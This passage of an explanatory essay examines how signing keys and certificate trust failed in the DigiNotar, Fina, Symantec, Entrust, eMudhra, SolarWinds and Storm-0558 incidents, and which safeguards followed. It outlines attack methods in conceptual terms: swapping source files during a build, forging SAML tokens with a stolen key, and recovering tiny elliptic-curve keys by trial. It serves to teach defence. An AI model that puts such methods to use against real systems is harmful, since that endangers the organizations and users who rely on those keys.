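The operator signs this root and publishes it. Altering or removing an old certificate would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier signed root could prove the tampering. The operator proves that the third certificate is in the log by supplying h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), which anyone with the certificate can use to recompute the root. In a log of a billion certificates, such a proof needs only about 30 hashes.

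If browsers had required certificates to be logged in 2011, they would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless he logged it. If he had logged it on 10 July, Google could have seen it within a day or so, more than three weeks before the mass interception in Iran began. The logs would also have given investigators the serial number of every forgery that browsers would accept. The intruder couldn't have backdated a forgery convincingly, because the logs, not the CA, set the timestamps.

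Logging exposes certificates that should not exist, but it doesn't reveal when someone has stolen a genuine certificate's private key. Researchers can, however, use the logs to identify which leaked keys matter. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) compared 945,560 leaked private keys with Google's historical records of logged certificates.

### Fina CA and the unread logs

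Someone also has to read the log entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a public DNS service that millions of devices rely on to look up websites. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and that someone had entered the wrong addresses.

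All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and has a public page for exploring the data. Yet it learned of the certificates only when outsiders wrote to it, about 18 months after the first one. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for bare IP addresses. Cloudflare admitted that it should have caught the problem earlier.

Nobody has found any sign that the certificates were misused, and Microsoft's was the only major root store that included Fina. But most programs other than browsers that send encrypted DNS queries don't require proof that a certificate was logged, so they would have accepted these certificates even if Fina had kept them secret. Cloudflare could find them afterwards only because Fina had logged them voluntarily.

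Watching the logs is also tedious for a large organization. A company that has 5,000 certificates and replaces each one every 47 days, as industry rules will require from 2029, will get more than 100 alerts a day about certificates it ordered itself. Unless a program compares the alerts with the company's orders, an employee is likely to miss an alert about a certificate the company did not order.

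### Key pinning and CAA records

Chrome had caught the forged Google certificate because the browser contained a list of Google's keys. From 2015 a standard made the same protection, called key pinning, available to every website. A site could send visitors' browsers a list of its keys and tell them to accept no others for a set period, such as a year. In 2011 this would have protected people in Iran who had already visited Yahoo or Facebook, but not first-time visitors.

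Browsers stopped letting sites pin their own keys because a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose an online shop pins two keys for a year and then loses both in a server failure. It can get a new certificate the same day, but its regular customers' browsers will reject that certificate for up to a year, and the shop can't send them a correction. An intruder who controlled the site for an hour could also pin a new key and demand a ransom for it. Few sites took the risk, and Chrome dropped the feature in 2019, followed by Firefox in 2020. Both browsers still ship with built-in pins for a small number of sites.

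A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record is a safer way for a website to restrict which certification authorities (CAs) may issue its certificates. The owner lists the permitted CAs in the domain's DNS settings, and since September 2017 every CA has had to check the list before issuing a certificate. A mistake in the list delays the next certificate but doesn't lock out visitors.

Browsers ignore CAA records, so the protection depends entirely on the CA's own systems. A CAA record could have stopped the Comodo intruder, who placed his orders through a reseller's account, if Google's record had named a different CA. It wouldn't have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who bypassed the company's checks on orders. It didn't help against Fina either, because CAs must check the records for domain names but not for IP addresses.

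### Block lists and shorter lifetimes

Mozilla had to release a new version of Firefox to block Comodo's forged certificates. Firefox and Chrome now download lists of blocked certificates, called OneCRL and CRLSet respectively, in the background, without an update or a restart. An attacker can't defeat these lists by blocking a browser's requests to the CA, because the browser already has the list. With such lists, browser makers could have blocked DigiNotar's certificates within hours of deciding to.

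Shorter lifetimes limit how long a certificate that nobody knows about stays valid. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule that reduces the maximum life of a website certificate, then 398 days, in three steps. The schedule also limits how long a CA can rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the domain.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check |
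|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The forged Google certificate was valid for two years. Under the 47-day limit it would have expired on 26 August 2011, two days before the Iranian user reported it, so the limit would hardly have shortened the interception. The limit would have been more useful for the certificates that DigiNotar couldn't identify, because all those issued in July would have expired by mid-September even if nobody had found them.

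None of this restrains someone who holds an intermediate's private key, because they can issue a new certificate whenever the old one expires. Intermediates and roots last for years. Mozilla (2023) noted that many root certificates are valid for 25 years or more, and it now stops trusting a root for websites once the key is 15 years old, with a transition period for older roots.

### Audits and public reports

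DigiNotar told no one outside the company about the forgeries for almost six weeks. CAs in the browsers' root programs now have to report their failures in public, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker. Under the rules of the CCADB, a database of CAs that the browser makers share, they must update an open report every week unless another date is set. Since June 2022, any serious audit finding has also needed its own report (Mozilla, 2022). Under the same rules, a faulty precertificate counts as a faulty certificate, so a CA can't excuse a mistake by saying it never issued the final version.

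Browser makers also want to know which intermediate certificates exist, so CAs must list them in the CCADB. Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates* (2021) counted nearly 3,000 of them under about 150 roots. A CA that signs an intermediate for another company is accountable for everything issued under it.

Many of the reports are about paperwork. Of the 50 cases on a list from Mozilla (2025), 31 were audit findings from two organizations, one of them the Dutch government's PKIoverheid. Only three were classed as wrongly issued certificates. But browser makers have relied on the accumulation of such reports, and on the logs, when deciding whether to keep trusting a CA.

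### Removing Symantec and Entrust in stages

DigiNotar was small enough for browsers to drop at once, but Symantec was too large. Google estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of valid website certificates in 2015. That year the logs exposed test certificates that Symantec's staff had created for google.com without Google's knowledge. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. Google then concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates, a figure Symantec disputed.

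Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. From December 2017, Symantec's customers had to get new certificates from systems run by another company. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert before that deadline. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting certificates issued before June 2016, and in October it stopped accepting the rest of the old ones. Websites had about a year from the final plan to replace their old certificates.

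Entrust, another long-established CA, lost Google's trust in 2024 after a series of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired, but rejected any whose earliest log timestamp was later than 11 November 2024. Chrome could enforce this date because Entrust couldn't backdate the timestamps. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate division, at the start of 2025.

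A browser maker can also restrict a root authority instead of removing it. *Certificate Blacklist* records that Google limited India's government root authority to certain Indian domains in 2014, after an agency under that authority issued an unknown number of improper certificates.

These gradual methods suit a careless CA whose keys are still secure. They give its customers time to move, while everyone else accepts some risk for a few more months. At DigiNotar that risk was too high because an intruder might have been able to use the keys.

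### The eMudhra key ceremony

eMudhra, a listed company in Bengaluru, mainly sells electronic signatures and related software. Website certificates brought in about 1 percent of its revenue. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its signing keys, and generated 16 key pairs for new intermediates. It planned to move them later to sites in the United States and Europe.

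According to Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, eMudhra was in a hurry because browser rules for new intermediates were due to change on 15 June, and Sectigo had to countersign the new certificates before then. Supply delays prevented the company from shipping the hardware with the keys inside, so it created the keys at its existing data center and rehearsed the transfer on the same day.

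eMudhra kept the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). To move a key, one HSM encrypts ("wraps") it and another decrypts ("unwraps") it. eMudhra's two sets of HSMs came from different manufacturers, so its staff wrote a Python script to move keys between them. For the rehearsal, they switched off the mode that restricts the first HSM to approved operations. The script read each unwrapped key from the computer's ordinary memory and used it to create a second copy. For eight of the keys, one faulty line in the script kept only the first byte, as iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* explains.

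A private key of this type is 48 bytes long, but the bad copies contained only one byte, a number between 0 and 255. The good keys were still in the HSM, but the bad copies had almost the same labels, and staff used them when requesting the certificates. Six of the resulting intermediate certificates were for websites and two were for code signing. Sectigo countersigned all eight in May, so software could trust them through Sectigo's root as well as eMudhra's.

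### Recovering the keys

These keys use elliptic-curve cryptography. The system has a fixed public starting point, G, and a rule for adding points together. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q that results from adding G to itself until there are d copies:

$$Q = dG = \underbrace{G + G + \dots + G}_{d \text{ copies}}$$

Anyone can read Q in the certificate. Working back from Q to d is hopeless if d is a random 116-digit number, since the best known methods would take about 2¹⁹², or 6 × 10⁵⁷, steps. But if d is below 256, an attacker can compute G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result equals Q. This takes at most 255 trials, because zero isn't a valid key. The same list of points works for all eight certificates.

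The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes*. They look like eight random bytes, as one would expect if the script had shortened eight good keys. Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, found that AI agents could recover them on the first attempt from a simple prompt.

Nobody noticed the error for almost 18 months, partly because a small private key produces valid signatures and the matching public key doesn't look small. The point 4G has two coordinates of up to 116 digits each, like any other point. The certificates also passed two annual audits. eMudhra now admits that it didn't test the strength of the keys or compare the certified public keys with the ones it had originally generated, and that either check would have exposed the error. It also points out that the industry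 rules don't require such a test of a CA's own keys.

Browser makers already knew that weak keys could be dangerous. In November 2011 Mozilla stopped trusting a Malaysian intermediate certificate authority under Entrust that had issued 22 certificates with weak keys, as Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in DigiCert Sdn. Bhd Intermediate Certificate Authority* (2011) reports. The Malaysian company was unrelated to the American DigiCert. Those weak keys belonged to individual websites, whereas each of eMudhra's keys could create a certificate for any website.

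### An earlier warning

eMudhra had a chance to find the mistake within weeks. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists for six of its new intermediates with signatures that didn't match their certificates. Sectigo noticed and e-mailed on 3 June, but eMudhra's filters quarantined the message, and a second one got through two days later. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company decided that someone had selected the wrong keys by hand. It signed the lists again with the keys that matched, automated the process and closed the case.

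The six appear, by name and number, to be the same website intermediates that turned out to have guessable keys. Staff may have first signed the lists with the good keys, which didn't match the certificates, and then corrected the error by switching to the weak ones. The 2025 report doesn't mention a second set of keys, so this is only an inference. If this is right, asking why each intermediate had two keys would have uncovered the problem 16 months earlier.

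Reviewers had other reasons to worry about eMudhra. It had listed the new intermediates in the shared database a few days late. In a second Mozilla Bugzilla report, also titled *eMudhra* (2025), a reviewer complained that the company kept ignoring reporting instructions and didn't seem to be learning from other CAs' mistakes. In November 2025 Google's staff found another late listing, from the year before. These lapses were minor and unrelated to the strength of the keys, but they were evidence that the company didn't check its work.

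### Fast browsers and slow devices

On 17 October 2026 a researcher who calls himself Wayne found the weak keys while checking the certificates in the CCADB. CAs must disclose their intermediates, which gave him the list to check but also made it available to attackers. He proved that he had the keys by using each one to sign the message "We have a problem here – Wayne", and sent the results to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

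Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC. By 22:59 its block had reached all Firefox users with standard settings, according to the timeline that eMudhra (2026) reproduces. Chrome blocked the certificates the same day, followed by Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October.

Google found no website certificates from the six intermediates in the logs before the block, according to The New Indian Express (2026). This is strong evidence that nobody had used the keys against browsers that require logging, since those browsers would have rejected an unlogged forgery. It is almost no evidence for other software, because an attacker intercepting the traffic of a banking app or payment terminal that doesn't check the logs would have had no reason to log the certificate. Code-signing certificates don't go into these logs either, so the logs can't be used to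 tell whether anyone had used the other two keys. India's technology ministry said that the impact on Indian websites had been "very limited," but it's hard to see how it could have known this.

Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* quotes the security researcher Scott Helme, who recovered the keys himself, as saying that "nobody had to steal anything." Anyone could have worked out eMudhra's keys at home from the public certificates, without leaving the kind of traces that investigators could look for at DigiNotar.

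Software other than browsers took much longer to protect. Many programs have their own copy of the root list and receive no notice when a CA revokes an intermediate. On Apple's computers, command-line tools such as curl and git kept trusting the certificates until a later system update, even after Safari had blocked them. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* explains that updating Go was not enough to protect programs written in the language, because their developers also had to rebuild them. Routers and payment terminals may never get a fix.

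To protect such software, Mozilla removed the eMudhra root above the weak intermediates from the list that many other programs copy, and Google announced the same removal for Chrome. This doesn't protect programs that accept Sectigo's countersignatures. Sectigo revoked them, but programs that ignore revocation will still accept them. The Czech site Root.cz therefore gave Linux administrators commands that remove an old Comodo root as well as eMudhra's, though removing the Comodo root could break any legitimate site that still depends on it.

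### Replacing the certificates and leaving the business

The eight intermediates had never issued a certificate to a customer, so revoking them disrupted nobody. Removing the root above them was more disruptive because about 30,800 working certificates depended on it, all belonging to one group of US institutions that eMudhra doesn't name. The company started replacing these certificates with ones from an older root, G1.

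On 22 October, eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business. The chairman said that complying with the rules had become more expensive while free certificates had cut into profits, according to UA.News' *eMudhra exits TLS business after weak keys incident*. Both may be true, but the timing suggests that the weak keys were the deciding factor. The shares fell 34 percent in three days, according to Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*. The certificate business brought in only 1 percent of revenue, so investors were evidently worried about more than that business.

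The company's assurances also proved unreliable. On 19 October it said that the other eight keys from the ceremony, which use the older RSA method, had gone through a different process and were safe. On 7 November it revoked those too. The script hadn't shortened them, but it had left their secret parts in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, and eMudhra couldn't show that it had followed its own rules in handling them. One of these intermediates had issued 130 certificates to recipients including universities, a county and eMudhra itself. The company published its full report on 10 November and expects the accounting firm KPMG to complete an outside review by 4 December.

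Chrome and Firefox then decided to treat G1 as they had treated Entrust. They will reject G1 certificates logged after 16 November but accept older ones until they expire. Apple said it would stop trusting any G1 certificate on 30 November, and Microsoft planned to start removing all ten remaining eMudhra roots on 16 November. The American institutions that had switched to G1 in October therefore had to replace their certificates again within weeks, this time with ones from another company.

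## SolarWinds Orion and forged sign-in tokens

The safeguards that followed DigiNotar help expose signatures that the rightful owner never approved, but they don't help when a company unknowingly signs malware itself. SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software, signed such malware in the spring of 2020. Its Orion software monitors the equipment on large networks, and Krebs on Security (2021) notes that many Fortune 500 companies and a broad swath of the US government used it. Intruders altered Orion while SolarWinds was building it, and thousands of customers downloaded the altered version.

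Inside some of those customers' networks, the same intruders stole the customer's token-signing key and used it to forge sign-ins to cloud services. This was a separate failure from the one at SolarWinds. Customers had trusted SolarWinds to know what it was signing, while the cloud services had trusted each customer's login server to issue tokens only for people who had really logged in. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* described the campaign, and the same security firm now calls the group APT29.

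### How the backdoor got into Orion

The intruders interfered while SolarWinds' build server was compiling Orion, which means turning its source code into a finished program.

They first broke into SolarWinds on 4 September 2019, by the company's own account. They began testing ways to insert code in October, and the malicious updates went out between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical report from a security firm that was helping SolarWinds to investigate, describes the tool that the intruders left on the build server. It worked roughly like this:

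1. Every second, the tool checked whether the server was compiling Orion.
2. If so, it confirmed that one particular source file was the version the intruders expected, and swapped in their own copy, which contained a backdoor.
3. The server compiled the program as usual.
4. The tool then put the original file back.

The check in step 2 protected the intruders from discovery, because a mismatched file could have made the build fail and led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. The intruders also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might have caused. A programmer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen only SolarWinds' own code, so even a careful review of the source would have found nothing.

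Customers couldn't catch the change by checking the signature either. If S is the source code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote and S′ is the version with the backdoor, the build server and the signing system produced

$$P' = \text{compile}(S'), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(k, \text{hash}(P'))$$

where k is SolarWinds' genuine key. The signature therefore passes every check that a customer's computer makes. The computer never compares P′ with S, and it couldn't, because SolarWinds keeps its source code private.

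The Hacker News (2021) reported preliminary evidence that the intruders had compromised the code-signing infrastructure as well as the build system. The tool CrowdStrike describes didn't need access to the signing system, because SolarWinds routinely signed the altered program itself. But a company that can't rule out such access has to consider what else the intruders may have signed. SolarWinds re-signed its products and had the old certificate revoked in March 2021.

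### 18,000 downloads and about 100 break-ins

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, and about 33,000 of them used Orion. On 14 December 2020 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a malicious version, according to Krebs on Security (2020). (The SEC later sued the company over its statements to investors.)

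Many news reports gave 18,000 as the number of victims. SolarWinds later explained that it had been counting downloads, and estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The Record reported that many customers had never installed the file, and that others ran Orion on networks without an internet connection, so the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders.

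SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but others came to similar conclusions. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of FireEye, the firm that discovered the backdoor, told Congress that dozens of organizations had been breached and thousands more had become vulnerable (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). CyberScoop reported nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies, slightly more than SolarWinds' maximum. Some of the difference may come from organizations that the group entered by other routes. *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, mentions guessed passwords and poorly secured administrator accounts.

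The intruders could have followed up in far more networks than the hundred they chose, but they mostly wanted sensitive e-mail and ways into other technology suppliers. A customer with the malicious version therefore had to find out whether it was one of the hundred. CISA sorted government networks into those that had never run a malicious version, those where the backdoor had at most made its first automatic contact, and those with signs of further activity. An agency could place itself in the middle group only if its records showed that nothing more had happened.

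### The second phone at FireEye

SolarWinds didn't notice the backdoor. It later acknowledged two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed connected with the attack, according to SC Media.

In late November 2020 FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone goes on sale, and Mandia later called the alert "severity-zero", according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Someone at FireEye asked the employee anyway and learned that the phone belonged to somebody else.

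More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. On 8 December the company announced that intruders had taken the tools it used to test its customers' defenses, but it still didn't know how they had got in. After its investigators ran out of other leads, they took apart the software on a SolarWinds server. They went through 50,000 lines of code to find the backdoor, as an executive explained in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

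By then 15 months had passed since the break-in at SolarWinds, and about nine since the first malicious update. The intruders had spent several months in FireEye's network, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. The campaign might have gone on much longer if they had not targeted a firm that investigates break-ins, or if they had chosen a less conspicuous way to keep their access. Mandia said the other victims did not know they had been breached until the authorities or a business partner told them.

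FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy then used a feature of the backdoor's code to switch it off. This made the backdoor very hard to use again, but it didn't remove intruders who had already moved to other machines.

### Limiting what Orion could reach

On 13 December, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or turn it off, and called this the only known remedy. Orion stored passwords for the equipment it managed, so agencies had to treat all those passwords as stolen.

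Senator Ron Wyden asked whether an ordinary firewall could have prevented the damage. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to contact unknown machines on the internet. CISA (2021) replied, agreeing that blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware. It had seen networks where a firewall blocked those connections and the intruders got no further.

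Using a firewall to block Orion's outbound connections is the best-supported answer to what customers could have done, because CISA saw it work. Customers also wouldn't have needed to know about the backdoor, since a program that can't connect to its makers can't receive their commands. CISA added that some agencies might not be able to block everything and that the method wouldn't work against every kind of intrusion. Security experts told SC Media of similar objections, pointing to the number of separate firewall policies that a large organization has to manage. A firewall around Orion also wouldn't have protected the victims whose passwords the group had guessed.

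When CISA let agencies run Orion again in January 2021, it required them to block the servers' internet traffic, keep them away from cloud accounts and store their logs elsewhere for at least 180 days. Logs covering 180 days would not have been enough to reconstruct the attack, because when FireEye published its findings they would have gone back only to mid-June, after most of the period in which SolarWinds distributed the backdoor.

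CISA also warned that a clean version of Orion still carried some risk, because the intruders had probably learned enough about the code to find other weaknesses. CISA closed the order in January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*).

### Checking the build

The most direct defense against a tampered build is to build the program more than once and compare the results. SolarWinds now compiles its software in three separate environments that different people control. If all three start from the same source and a hidden tool alters the build in one, that build will differ from the others. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

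Comparing builds from the three environments takes extra work because many build systems write the time or a folder name into the program. Even untampered builds therefore differ until developers remove such details. The comparison also can't detect malicious code that is already in the source all three environments use. Outsiders can't repeat it for software like Orion because they don't have the source.

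In 2021 Google proposed a framework called SLSA, in which the build service signs a record of the source code and steps that produced a program. Customers can check this record without seeing the source. But an intruder who controls the build service can make it sign a false record, so SLSA's stricter levels require each build to run in isolation and the signing key to be kept where the build steps cannot access it.

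The US government relied more on paperwork. An executive order of May 2021 called for secure build environments, and from 2022 federal agencies were supposed to collect signed declarations from their software suppliers. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and left the choice to each agency. A declaration makes a supplier answerable for its practices, but SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith in the spring of 2020 because it did not yet know that attackers had compromised its builds.

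### An ordinary federated login

The forged sign-ins exploited federated login, in which an organization's login server vouches for its employees to outside services. Many organizations use Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft's program for such servers, with a common standard called SAML. Suppose an employee, Ana, wants to read her office e-mail in Microsoft's cloud:

1. Ana opens the mail service, which sends her browser to her employer's login server.
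2. The login server checks her password and her second factor, such as a code from her phone.
3. It writes a short statement that gives her identity, the server that vouches for her and the period for which the statement is valid. It signs this with the employer's token-signing key.
4. Ana's browser delivers the signed statement to the mail service.
5. The service checks the signature with the employer's public key, checks the dates and opens her mailbox.

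If m is the statement, σ the signature, pk the employer's public key and t the time, the main test in step 5 is

$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{start}} \le t \le t_{\text{end}}$$

This test does not check Ana's password or the code from her phone. Microsoft's *Token-Signing Certificates* calls the key pair the most important validation mechanism in any federated partnership.

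### Forging the statement

According to CISA, the intruders stole the token-signing key from the AD FS server at some victims. With the key, an intruder can skip steps 1 to 3. He writes a statement in Ana's name on his own computer, signs it and delivers it to the mail service, which performs step 5 as before.

The intruder needs neither Ana's password nor her second factor, because only step 2 uses them, so changing her password does not stop the next forgery. He also writes the statement himself, so he can name an administrator instead of Ana, choose the validity period and claim that the user passed a second check.

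The security firm CyberArk had described all this three years earlier. In *Golden SAML*, Reiner (2017) pointed out that an intruder could make the statements almost anywhere, and that some services would accept a user who didn't exist. He found that Amazon's cloud service rejected any statement more than five minutes old, whatever dates it contained. This limit stops someone from reusing an old statement, but a thief with the key can still make new ones.

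Intruders, too, had known and used the method since at least 2017, according to a US National Security Agency (NSA) passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*.

Reiner didn't consider token forgery a vulnerability in SAML or in any company's product, because the intruder first needs control of the account that runs the login server. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) takes the same position. Every part did work as designed, but the design lets anyone who has one key from that server sign in as any employee without a password or phone, and many organizations had not protected the server accordingly.

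The intruders stole keys from the organizations that used them, not from a central provider, so each theft exposed only one organization, whereas the theft at RSA put thousands of customers at risk at once. Keeping their own keys did not protect these victims, because the intruders already had a way into their networks, in many cases through a supplier's update.

CISA found that the intruders sometimes used administrator rights in a victim's cloud account to add their own login server to the list the account trusted. They could then sign statements with their own key, without having to steal one.

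### Replacing a token-signing key

An organization can make a new token-signing key in minutes, but it has to do so twice to shut out a thief who stole the old one. Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* explains that the company's cloud login service, now called Entra ID, keeps information about both the current certificate and the previous one. If a thief has key A and the organization switches to key B, the service keeps A and B and might still accept the thief's forgeries. Once the organization registers key C, the service keeps only B and C, and A stops working.

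Every other service that trusts the login server needs the new public key too. A Microsoft employee warned on a Microsoft forum in 2021 that changing the certificate has a "massive impact" on these applications if nobody tells their operators. An organization with 200 connected applications may have to arrange 200 updates, and employees can't log in to any that haven't been updated.

The new key also doesn't end sessions the intruder has already opened. After accepting a signed statement, a cloud service gives the browser a separate pass so the user doesn't have to log in again every hour. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* therefore tells administrators to revoke these passes after changing the certificates.

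These steps don't help if the intruder still controls the login server, because he can take the new key. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* therefore puts the steps in a strict order. An agency with signs of further activity had to disconnect its network from the internet, remove the malware, rebuild machines and replace its passwords and other secrets before it cleaned up its cloud accounts. CISA expected each network to be offline for three to five days. It gave agencies until 16 July 2021, seven months after FireEye's discovery.

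### Hardware, log comparison and cloud login

Forged sign-ins still work. In *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database*, Mathew (2026) calls them one of the most effective ways to impersonate users of Microsoft's systems. In a recent test attack on a client, his team at Mandiant, the investigations firm that Mandia founded and Google now owns, recovered the active signing key and forged a sign-in for a top-level administrator, which Entra ID accepted.

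Mathew recommends moving the key into a hardware security module (HSM), so that an intruder can't copy it from the server's disk. As at Adobe and DigiNotar, an intruder who controls the server may still be able to use the HSM to sign, but only while he remains in the network. An HSM also doesn't stop an intruder who adds his own login server to the trusted list.

Organizations can also compare the cloud service's log with the login server's records to find sign-ins that the server has no record of approving. Mathew stresses that neither record is enough alone, because a forgery looks like any other federated sign-in in the cloud service's log. The comparison works only if the intruder can't edit the login server's records, so it makes sense to send copies to a separate machine as they are written. If the intruder uses the login server to sign a forged token, the server may also record it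 as a normal one.

A more thorough remedy is for an organization to stop using its own login server. CISA advised organizations to avoid federation whenever possible, and Microsoft recommended cutting the link between office networks and the cloud. Employees then log in directly with the cloud provider, which checks their passwords and second factors. Organizations that keep AD FS can now set Entra ID to check the second factor itself, so an intruder can no longer get in with a forged statement alone.

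After such a move, many applications still accept signed statements, but from the cloud login service. The security company Semperis (2024) showed that an intruder could forge these as well, and named the variant Silver SAML. The attack depends on customers creating the signing key themselves and uploading it to Entra ID, because an intruder may find a copy they left behind. If Entra ID generates the key, the customer has no copy to lose but relies on Microsoft to protect the key. In 2023, intruders used one of Microsoft's own signing keys to read government e-mail.

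## Stolen keys and sessions at Microsoft and Okta

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read other people's e-mail. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government. The forgeries worked much like those in the SolarWinds campaign, but the signing key belonged to Microsoft rather than to one of its customers. With it, the group could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for companies and governments.

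The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organizations but depended on Microsoft for much of what it learned about the company's systems.

That autumn, intruders also got into customers' accounts at Okta, which runs sign-ins for thousands of businesses. They used working session tokens that customers had uploaded to Okta's support desk, so they didn't need a signing key.

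### The consumer key from 2016

Microsoft had two sign-in systems. The older one served consumers, such as Hotmail users, and the newer one, Entra ID, served organizations. Each had its own signing keys, and a consumer key was supposed to give access only to consumer accounts.

Providers replace, or "rotate", signing keys so that a stolen one eventually stops working. Microsoft had automated this for organizations, but its staff rotated consumer keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021 the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys. It had planned to retire a key issued in 2016 in March 2021 but put this off. It had no alert for aging keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

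A second mistake let the consumer key open business mail. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one list, for applications that served both kinds of customer. An application using the list had to make two checks:

$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad pk \in K_{\text{account type}}$$

The first check is the signature test that the SolarWinds forgeries passed. The second tests whether the public key pk belongs to K, the set of keys for that type of account, consumer or business. Microsoft's code library performed only the first check. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers switched to the common list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library performed both. The mail system would therefore accept a statement signed with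 a key meant for Hotmail and give access to a State Department mailbox.

The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 personal accounts of people connected with them. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The key could have opened many more accounts, and Microsoft thinks the group held back to avoid detection. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could also have signed tokens for many other kinds of application, but Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for e-mail.

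### The log that cost extra

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of each time a program opened mail in a mailbox. Staff had listed the programs that normally did so, and the rule flagged unusual activity. It had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft.

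The department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft license. Few, if any, of the other victims did. Microsoft switched the log on for them afterwards but couldn't recreate the missing entries. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but records later showed access from 6 June.

CISA reproduced as much of the attack as it could without the key and concluded that the group couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the log. Other victims could therefore have detected the attack too, but they would have needed both the license and staff to analyze the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations examined the log in detail because it is so large.

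Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft realized that its own systems had never issued the intruders' tokens.

By 3 July Microsoft had disabled the key, corrected the faulty check and replaced other signing keys. (The Board's report dates the disabling to 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered the key's role, so one of the dates is probably wrong.) No customer had to install anything, whereas RSA had to send out millions of new tokens. Disabling the key also helped the investigation, because no Microsoft system was using it any longer and any new token signed with it had to be a forgery.

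### Why a provider's key reaches further

An intruder who steals one company's token-signing key can impersonate that company's employees. With Microsoft's key, an intruder could impersonate any of its consumer customers and, because of the missing check, its business customers too.

The Board recommended giving customers separate keys where possible. Oracle's cloud service already requires each customer to have its own key pair. With separate keys, a thief who copies one can impersonate only that customer's users, but this helps only if the thief can't copy the other keys from the same place.

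Where possible, Google instead records each credential it issues in a database and checks the database when someone presents one. A thief with the signing key can forge a token with a valid signature, but must also get it into the database. This method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider for sign-ins.

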